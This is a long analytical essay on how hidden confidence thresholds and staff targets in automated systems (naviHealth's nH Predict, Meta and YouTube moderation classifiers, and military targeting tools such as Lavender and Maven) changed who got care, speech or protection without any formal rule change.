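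HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and restored some payments automatically. When it restarted in March 2026, it put a payroll check back at the start of the process, gave parents a month to respond before suspending anything, and opened only 50 cases a week at first. The first rollout still saved an estimated £60 million, and the auditors want HMRC to keep trying such methods.

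Staff at the workshop knew they were moving the check, but they were trying to solve a staffing problem, and HMRC's internal auditors found that nobody had formally assessed how the move would affect claimants. As with the police threshold, there was hardly any procedure for approving the change. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing after the pilot, but its remit did not cover how HMRC handled enquiries, so nobody had to tell the board that the process had changed. HMRC also had no senior official or committee responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine use.

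### How a predicted stay became a limit

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, covers rehabilitation in a nursing home while the patient meets its medical criteria. Many members get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. Some of these insurers hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage such stays. Its software, nH Predict, scores a patient's mobility, activity and cognition and estimates the length of stay. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a sample report that went to the patient's health plan "for consideration in authorizing care".

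The estimate comes from about six million earlier stays. Those records show when patients left, which may not be when they were well enough to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, points out in a press account held by the AI Incident Database that people also leave because they can't pay or their insurance is poor. A forecast trained on such stays can accurately predict when a patient will leave and still be a bad guide to what the patient needs. If an insurer ends stays on the predicted day, the next set of records will make the forecast look even more accurate.

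Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, followed one patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited that prediction as evidence that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, although those criteria concern her condition and not how long similar patients stayed.

In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%, according to documents obtained by STAT and summarized in another press account in the AI Incident Database. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. STAT's own summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls the 1% an "overall target", which suggests it applied to a group of patients rather than to each one.

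For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is half a day and 1% is four hours. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, and the time patients need varies around its prediction with a standard deviation of five days (an invented figure). If patients stayed exactly as long as they needed, only about 8% of stays would fall within 3% of the prediction, and about 3% within 1%, so applying either target to each case would be absurd. Averages over 100 patients vary less, and a case manager who never changed a stay would meet the 3% target about 68% of the time and the 1% target about 26% of the time. To meet the 1% target reliably, the manager would have to shorten some stays or lengthen others, and an insurer has little reason to want longer ones. With any realistic variation, narrowing the margin pushes the manager to change discharge dates to match the predictions.

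UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. NaviHealth says the tool helps plan a patient's discharge and that its predictions "are estimates only", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. Both statements could be true of the written procedure even if case managers followed the predictions in practice. They would be harder to reconcile with medical directors citing a prediction as a reason to deny coverage.

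Patients and their families sued in November 2023. In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company ended or refused coverage based on the model rather than patients' medical needs. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. Plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the case now depends on whether they did.

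Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that in September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first round of evidence to the named patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. Some of these must go back to 2017, before the company began using the tool, so that the patients can compare its practices before and after. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules inside the model.

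The order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the patients' account, but the company may have changed other things when it brought in a contractor to manage this care, so the increase alone doesn't show whether nH Predict caused it. The court has not decided whether nH Predict determines coverage.

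It will probably not do so soon. In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they can sue as a class. The court's earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025) had already set April 2027 as the end of trial-expert work. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence to the patients' claim that members overpaid for their insurance. The company wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that it could have done so months earlier.

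If STAT's documents mean what they appear to, managers at naviHealth chose the targets deliberately, and case managers knew about them because their jobs depended on meeting them. Patients saw a denial letter, and their doctors saw a decision they often disagreed with, but neither could tell that the permitted margin had shrunk from 3% to 1% between one year and the next. Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms both have formal amendment procedures, but a staff performance target goes through neither. The documents from before and after 2019 should help establish whether this target changed who received care.

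## How do confidence settings change what may be posted online?

Social media companies publish detailed rules on what users may not post, but they rarely say how sure they must be that a post breaks a rule before they act on it. They set this threshold in their software and can change it for one country, language or type of offence without changing the published rule.

### From a score to a lost account

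Platforms score posts with software called a classifier, which estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule, such as the one against hate speech. If the score exceeds a high threshold, the platform removes the post automatically. If the score is lower, the platform may only send the post to a human reviewer or "demote" it, which means showing it to fewer people. YouTube tells users that in most cases its systems just flag content for a trained reviewer.

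Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also keeps banks of images and videos it has already judged, and treats every new copy like the original. This can multiply a single mistake. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer wrongly added to a bank. Of the 215 users who appealed against the resulting removals, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. (The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations do not.)

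A removal may also add a strike to the user's account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that Meta's strikes expire after a year and that the company disables accounts that collect enough of them. A lower confidence threshold for removing posts can therefore cause more people to lose their accounts, even if the strike limit stays the same.

Every threshold implies a judgment about which mistakes are worse. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment breaks the rules, $a$ the harm of hiding a permitted comment and $b$ the harm of leaving up a prohibited one. Hiding the comment does less harm on average if $pb > (1-p)a$, so a platform that hides everything above a threshold $t$ behaves as if

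$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a threshold of 80%, hiding a permitted comment counts as four times as bad as missing a prohibited one, and at 25% it counts as a third as bad. This assumes that the scores are accurate, meaning, for example, that a quarter of the comments scored 25% break the rules. Outsiders generally can't check whether the scores are accurate.

### YouTube without its reviewers

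In spring 2020 the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers to catch its software's mistakes. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers normally clear millions of videos each quarter that the software has flagged. YouTube chose to let the software remove many videos unchecked, knowing that some would be harmless, rather than act only on those the remaining reviewers had time to check.

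Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, which YouTube said was more than double the previous quarter's number. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those categories more than tripled.

YouTube didn't say whether it had also lowered any thresholds, but it could have achieved much of this without doing so, because it could now remove videos whose scores would previously have sent them to a reviewer.

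Between the first and second quarters, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstated videos from 41,000 to 161,000, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube reversed about 25% of appealed removals in the first quarter and about 50% in the second. The videos reinstated in the second quarter were only 1.4% of all removals, but users had appealed fewer than 3%. If the removals nobody appealed were wrong as often, YouTube took down more than five million videos by mistake that quarter. The true number is probably well below that, because people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong.

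YouTube made this choice openly. It explained the trade-off, put more staff on appeals and mostly withheld strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. Users knew that the rule had become stricter in practice, but not by how much.

Moderation with few human reviewers is becoming normal. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta has replaced about half of its human moderation with AI and wants to exceed 90% by late 2026. Thresholds, or the prompts that replace them when a language model moderates, will then determine the outcome of more cases without human review.

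### Comments from the Palestinian territories

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, Wall Street Journal, 2023) reported that Meta's managers made the automatic filters stricter. It reported that when the comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta made the filters stricter again, but only there.

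US Senator Elizabeth Warren's office set out the newspaper's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful if its systems were 80% certain that it broke the rules. The company halved this threshold to 40% across part of the Middle East, then lowered it to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. By the formula above, the drop from 80% to 25% means that Meta gave one-twelfth as much weight as before to hiding a permitted comment, relative to missing a prohibited one. Meta did not need to reword its hate speech rule to make these changes.

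Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of the Journal's article, cites a Meta spokesperson who said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold further to match the results in other regions. Meta seems to have aimed for a similar amount of visible abuse everywhere. As a result, a comment with a score of 30% would disappear if its author was in Ramallah but not if the author was in Haifa.

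If the classifier was accurate, a higher rate of abuse in one region did not justify treating two comments with the same score differently. The lower threshold is easier to defend if the classifier gave abuse in Palestinian Arabic scores that were too low, and Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools had trouble with the dialect. But such trouble can also cause a classifier to score harmless comments too high, and a 2022 review by the consultancy BSR had found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user during violence in May 2021.

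Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), a follow-up letter, adds that Meta admitted internally in October 2023 that it wasn't using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram, because the classifier didn't work well enough. The 40% threshold may have had no effect on those comments.

Meta said in mid-October that it was lowering the threshold at which its software stops recommending posts, and BNN Bloomberg reported that it was also making potentially offensive comments less visible. Meta gave no percentages and did not mention a separate setting for Palestinians. Managers had chosen that setting outside any public process for changing the rules, so it was a hidden decision.

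In January 2024 Meta told Warren that it had lowered the confidence level for automatic action after the attack. Her office complained that the reply still didn't acknowledge the lower threshold for Palestinians. The office asked for a list of every such regional change in the past five years, with the dates, reason, new level and number of posts affected.

Users had much less information. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries, which it says may not be representative. Such a collection can show that people are losing posts they think the rules allow, but not whether the platform has moved a threshold, reinterpreted a rule or made the usual mistakes on many more posts.

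### The case for moving fast

Platforms have a reasonable argument for adjusting thresholds without consulting anyone. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments after the attack, and no company can multiply its reviewers by five in a week. A video of a hostage can spread around the world before a committee decides what to do. Regulators were also pressing platforms to act. The European Union sent Meta a formal request for information about its measures against possibly illegal content.

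In two decisions from December 2023, the Oversight Board partly accepted the argument, agreeing that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, including tighter limits on speech. Meta told the Board that it had lowered its removal thresholds for graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying in posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video under the rule on graphic content, which prohibits videos of bodies with visible internal organs. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because the classifier's confidence score for a violation was high. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again, could not tell whether it showed internal organs,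 and restored it behind a warning screen.

The Board thought the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. That is hard to know, because a score high enough to dismiss an appeal might have exceeded the old threshold too. The automated appeal is the clearer failure, because it reused the classifier score that had already decided the case and so gave the user no protection if that score was wrong.

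The measures also outlasted the conditions that had prompted them. Meta called the lower thresholds temporary, but on 11 December, nine weeks after the attack, it still had not restored the old ones. In the Board's view, by November, when the hospital video appeared, terrorists were no longer using social media to broadcast their atrocities, and journalists had limited access to Gaza, which made ordinary people's videos more valuable.

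Meta was slow to announce changes to its written rules as well. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the company at first removed all videos showing the moment of a kidnapping, even if the poster condemned it. But families were sharing the videos to raise awareness. Around 20 October Meta began allowing them from selected accounts that are guaranteed extra human review, and on 16 November it extended the exception to everyone. It did not announce either change until 5 December.

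The Board has recommended several remedies:

- Meta should tell users when software made the decision about their post.
- It should publish the number of automated removals under each rule, and the share that human reviewers later reversed.
- It should take another look at banked images and videos if many users appeal successfully.
- It should have a principled and transparent framework for moderation in crises.

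In its June 2026 decision on account bans, the Board added that users who lose an account should learn what part automation played. None of this would require Meta to publish its thresholds. But regularly publishing reversal rates for each rule and region would probably expose a large cut in a threshold, though only if people decided the appeals. More wrongful removals lead to more successful appeals, as they did at YouTube.

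The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. In the hospital decision, the Board was still urging Meta to make progress on publishing the reversal figures and to share evidence that it was telling users about automation.

### Meta asks for more certainty

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in a video that the company's filters would require "much higher confidence" before taking down content. For less severe violations, Meta would wait until someone reported a post. Zuckerberg called the changes a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

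Meta had a strong reason for the change. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of these removals, or hundreds of thousands a day, may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by raising thresholds and turning off the systems that made too many errors.

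EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. Actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million over the same period. The amount of prohibited content on Meta's platforms stayed about the same in most areas. At first glance, the old thresholds removed a lot of permitted speech and did little to reduce prohibited content.

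But Meta had also relaxed its written rules on subjects such as immigration and gender that January. Some previously prohibited posts were now allowed, which would reduce both the removals and the measured amount of prohibited content. The published totals can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new thresholds. Meta also didn't publish the old or new thresholds, so nobody outside the company could tell whether "much higher confidence" meant 85% or 99%.

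### Advertisers at 95%

In November 2025, Reuters revealed a threshold for a different rule when it reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta prohibits scam ads, but the documents show that it banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win an ad auction. An advertiser that Meta considered 90% likely to be a fraudster could therefore keep advertising if it paid more.

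By the earlier formula, a 95% threshold treats banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. The threshold for Palestinian users' comments treated wrongly hiding one as only a third as bad as leaving up one that broke the rules. A ban can ruin a business, while hiding a comment usually does much less damage. But a missed fraudster also does more harm than a missed insult, because people lose their savings.

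The documents suggest that revenue influenced how strict Meta was. In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. Like the invented benefits agency's staffing quota, such a limit can override the threshold the team thinks is right. Large customers also got more chances. Meta would block a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes.

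Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents present "a selective view". He said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests, the higher prices reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reuters quotes no denial of the 95% threshold.

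A lower threshold would have solved only part of the problem, because Meta's written policy was also too narrow. When Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff found that 77% of them violated the spirit of the policy but not its letter.

People who saw these ads could not have known that Meta had already rated the advertiser a probable fraudster. Advertisers who paid the higher prices might have noticed the increase, but they had little reason to tell anyone.

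### What the Digital Services Act reveals

YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025 announced changes that applied broadly and that they could defend on principle. The public knows exact percentages only from leaks, which revealed a stricter standard for one population and a lenient one for paying customers. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that outsiders can't rely on voluntary announcements.

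The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, and to publish regular reports that include the accuracy of their automated systems. The first reports to follow a common template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large platforms' reports from this round with the 630 million statements the same platforms had sent to the database.

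A statement gives the grounds for a decision and some facts about the procedure, but does not include the post or its score. Researchers could therefore see a jump in automated removals without being able to tell whether the platform had lowered a threshold or users had posted more prohibited material, both of which happened in October 2023.

The records also don't reliably show whether software made the decision. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. The common template has not solved such problems. Trujillo and colleagues found that all eight platforms had problems with consistency and completeness, and that some still submitted conflicting information to the two systems. Many also failed to break down their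 accuracy figures by language, as the rules require.

Good accuracy figures would be more useful than the statements. The template includes precision and recall, the share of prohibited posts that the system catches. If a platform lowers a threshold, recall should rise and precision should fall, so the two figures together could reveal a change that removal counts can't. But a six-month report will average out a change that lasts a few weeks or affects a small group.

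Three Meta employees identify another gap. The Act requires platforms to report how accurate their systems were, but not to declare beforehand how accurate they should be, and it doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose a simple check for platforms that do declare a target. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself admits was wrong, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If $R$ is the number of reversed removals, $D$ the number of all removals and $b$ the error rate the platform has said it will tolerate, the platform has missed its target whenever

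$$\frac{R}{D} > b.$$

In their example, a platform that tolerates 3% errors removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. The platform could prove it stayed within its 3% limit only by showing that more than 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error, for instance because the user had supplied new evidence. The check needs no sample and no assumptions about who appeals. Low participation or wrongly rejected appeals make it less likely to detect a problem, but they can't produce a false alarm.

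YouTube's 1.4% from 2020 is a rough minimum of this kind, because YouTube may have removed some of the reinstated videos in the previous quarter. Agarwal and colleagues insist on matching each reversal to the period of the original removal. YouTube had also not declared a tolerable error rate, so there was no target to compare the figure with.

The Act requires the largest platforms to break down accuracy by the official languages of EU member states. Arabic and Hebrew are not among them, so even if Meta complied fully, the required figures would not cover most of the comments for which it lowered its threshold to 25%, the most extreme change described here.

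## Did software loosen the rules for choosing military targets?

In October 2023, the Israeli army was choosing people and buildings to bomb in Gaza, partly with software that rated how likely someone was to be a militant. The army was also applying looser rules than in earlier wars. In the best-documented change, the military leadership issued an order raising the number of civilians an officer could risk killing. Intelligence officers have also described a change in who counted as a militant, which seems to have been a response to the demand for targets.

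### Three standards in one strike

Before an army bombs someone, it has to decide how sure it must be that the person is a fighter, how many civilians it is willing to kill in the strike, and how much checking to require before anyone approves it. Under the laws of war, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must do everything feasible to verify the target. None of these rules contains a number, so the army has to set its own thresholds or leave them to individual officers.

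The standards affect the number of deaths very differently. Let $p$ be the probability that the target really is a fighter and $c$ the number of bystanders the strike kills. On average,

$$\text{civilian deaths per strike} = c + (1-p).$$

If the army is right about 90% of its targets and every strike kills 20 bystanders, each strike kills an average of 20.1 civilians. Over ten strikes, replacing every wrong target with a right one would save one civilian, while halving the number of bystanders killed would save 100. Misidentification is still serious, because one strike in ten would kill 21 civilians with no military advantage to weigh against their deaths.

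### What six officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call revealed a program called Lavender. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) relays that the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, but adds that it could not verify the officers' accounts.

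According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 in about five 40-hour weeks.

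The figure of 37,000 was a peak. One officer explained that the total kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defense workers, who helped the Hamas government but posed little danger to soldiers. Officers also described being pressed to supply more targets. One recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system because the number of strikes had fallen. Nobody senior had ordered this, and in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. A quota of strikes lowers the threshold when strong cases run out, as the benefits agency's quota does.

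The 90% accuracy figure would no longer have applied once the army lowered its threshold. Suppose staff had checked a list of 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 were wrongly marked, and lowering the threshold then added 17,000 more, of whom only 60% were militants. The full list of 37,000 would contain 8,800 wrong names, an error rate of 24%, while officers went on citing 10%. (Apart from the 37,000 total and the 10%, these numbers are invented.) The error rate also depends on the definition of an operative. A checker who counts a Hamas-employed police officer as an operative will record a correct match, even if the laws of war protect that officer as a civilian.

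RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, says the army likely has a threshold for deciding whether a strike is warranted. Nobody has published that threshold. RUSI recommends that analysts corroborate even a score near 100% with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources.

### The army's denial

The army rejects the officers' account. In IDF (2024), a public statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and denies that the database is a list of people eligible for attack. The army says that an analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm in that case. It says its regulations do not allow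 an analyst to rely solely on a person's inclusion in the database. It also argues that the tool makes analysts better informed and less prone to error.

One of the six officers agreed with part of this defense. According to Ynet, the officer thought Lavender was more reliable than soldiers on the ground, because everyone had lost people on 7 October, while the machine was objective.

Most of the army's statement describes what its procedures require, and it gives no error rate, threshold or typical time per target. The officers described what they did. Both accounts could be largely true, as with naviHealth's predictions of nursing-home stays, because an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander can all approve a target quickly. But the accounts conflict over whether the army released its officers from the duty to check. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis,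 finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and says the main issue is what analysts did after the software's initial assessment.

### The order of 7 October

The army raised its limit on civilian deaths before it approved wide use of Lavender's list. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas began its attack on Israel, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times revealed the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024). The order covered thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites that had not been the focus of earlier campaigns. Officers could now strike a junior fighter at home among relatives and neighbors, instead of waiting until he was alone outside.

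In earlier wars, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths in a strike, and only rarely ten or more. The army now accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior Hamas leaders. On 8 October the leadership also allowed strikes across Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and it removed that limit two days later.

The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence for Lavender's moving threshold. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets. The army acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but maintained that its methods followed the law, according to a news agency's summary in Country News. The officers who spoke about Lavender had independently mentioned a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant.

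The leadership had reason to act quickly, because Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people and taken more than 250 hostages, and commanders feared another attack. The laws of war allow an army to accept more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater, and an army facing invasion can argue that the advantage is greater. That argument is weaker for striking a junior fighter asleep at home weeks later. The army seems to have recognized this, because in November it halved the limit for low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, according to Kingsley and colleagues.

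The people with authority over the limit directly ordered the change, so it was neither drift nor a hidden decision. But the order was secret, and its text became public only in December 2024.

### Whether the software mattered

Weeks after revealing Lavender, +972 Magazine published *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, in which experts in law and technology argued that human decisions, rather than Lavender, were to blame for the destruction. Military officials had lowered the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. The technology journalist Brian Merchant said that AI gives armies a rationale for an agenda they already had.

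The timing supports this argument, since the 7 October order came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's list. But the effect of a limit per strike depends on how many strikes the army can justify. At one strike per name, a limit of 20 bystander deaths would allow at most 2,000 deaths for a list of 100 names, and 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population, for a list of 37,000. The army came nowhere near that number, though its written limit would have allowed it.

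In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that software closed the gap between how many strikes the government wanted and how many the army's procedures could support. About two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. According to the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

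That is about 430 targets a day. At that pace, the short-lived daily limit of 500 endangered civilians would have allowed little more than one per target, so the army could not have hit so many targets, with many strikes near the limit of 20, unless it dropped the daily limit. Some people familiar with the army's practices argued in a report carried by the NZ Herald that automation enabled the higher tolerance by making it easier to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. Nobody outside the army can tell how many of the 15,000 targets came from software. Many were buildings, for which the army had a separate tool called Habsora ("the Gospel"). The army says that tool, too, only makes suggestions for analysts to examine.

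Software may also have loosened the limit of 20 directly, because applying the limit requires an estimate of how many civilians are in the building. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters story on the Times investigation, reports that the army often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on phone use across a neighborhood. In earlier campaigns, the army had commonly watched the specific building.

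Suppose 60 people normally live in an apartment block and phone data suggest that three-quarters of the neighborhood has left. The model would estimate that 15 people remain, so an officer could approve the strike. But if every family there had stayed, the strike would endanger 60 people, three times the limit, even though the officer had followed the order. The model could also overestimate how many people are in an empty building, which could prevent a strike that would have harmed nobody. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents the army's use of AI as a way to assess and reduce civilian harm, which it can be if the estimates are good.

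### What testimony leaves open

| Standard | Orders and regulations | Reported practice | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure the army must be | Analysts may not rely on the database alone, according to the army | The bar for an operative moved, and officers were under pressure to find targets | The threshold on any given day, and who set it |
| Civilian deaths it will risk | Up to 20 per strike from 7 October, more for senior leaders | A rough model estimated who was in the building | How far the estimates fell below the true numbers |
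| How much checking it requires | An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each have a role | About 20 seconds per target in some cases | How common such short checks were, and for how long |

Only the change in the middle row is known to have come from an order. Moving Lavender's bar would be a hidden decision if a commander chose each new level, but closer to the middle case if analysts adjusted it to keep up with demand without thinking of it as a rule. The officers' accounts are compatible with either explanation.

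More soldiers have since spoken in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage and based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor argue that the soldiers describe orders and policies rather than departures from them, and that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. On that view, "drift" would be a misleading word for almost everything that happened. Not all of the film's evidence is new, because Abraham, who also wrote the Lavender investigation, had already published some of the testimony in news reports.

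Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects more specifically that the witnesses saw only part of the chain, and that intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to a commander's decision. This is a fair objection to an intelligence officer's account of why a commander approved a strike, but it has less force against an officer's account of how long they spent on each name.

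The legal conclusions depend on these disputed facts. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That claim would be much harder to defend if the army used the program only as it says, to help analysts find relevant files.

Casualty records provide evidence that doesn't depend on soldiers' memories. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the Times on the London-based monitor's own data. In October 2023, Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere in the world.

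The army's higher limit of 20 expected deaths per strike could explain the increase in deadly strikes, but so could the larger number of strikes, since the army was hitting at least three times as many targets a day as in 2014. Airwars can record who died but not how many deaths an officer expected, so a strike that killed 15 people could reflect a high tolerance for deaths, a bad estimate or a misidentified target.

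The death toll is less disputed than it was. Ben Daniel reports that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and that Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. But the ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, so we can't tell from the total how much any of the three standards changed.

### Maven in Somalia and Iran

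The United States' own targeting software began as Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used computer vision to find objects in drone footage. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept with Airwars, found no evidence that the software had made strikes more accurate, which advocates had expected it to do.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures for Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, compared with 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Most of the threefold increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that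 reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, but with so few strikes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The written rule had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That change alone could explain the additional strikes and deaths. The Intercept acknowledges such factors and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

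Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarizes a case from the same investigation. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends, and a ground commander called in an attack. The friends died and the worker lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, so even in this known case, the public can't tell how much the detection influenced the commander.

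Maven is now much more important to US operations. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. According to Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the war against Iran, which began in February 2026.

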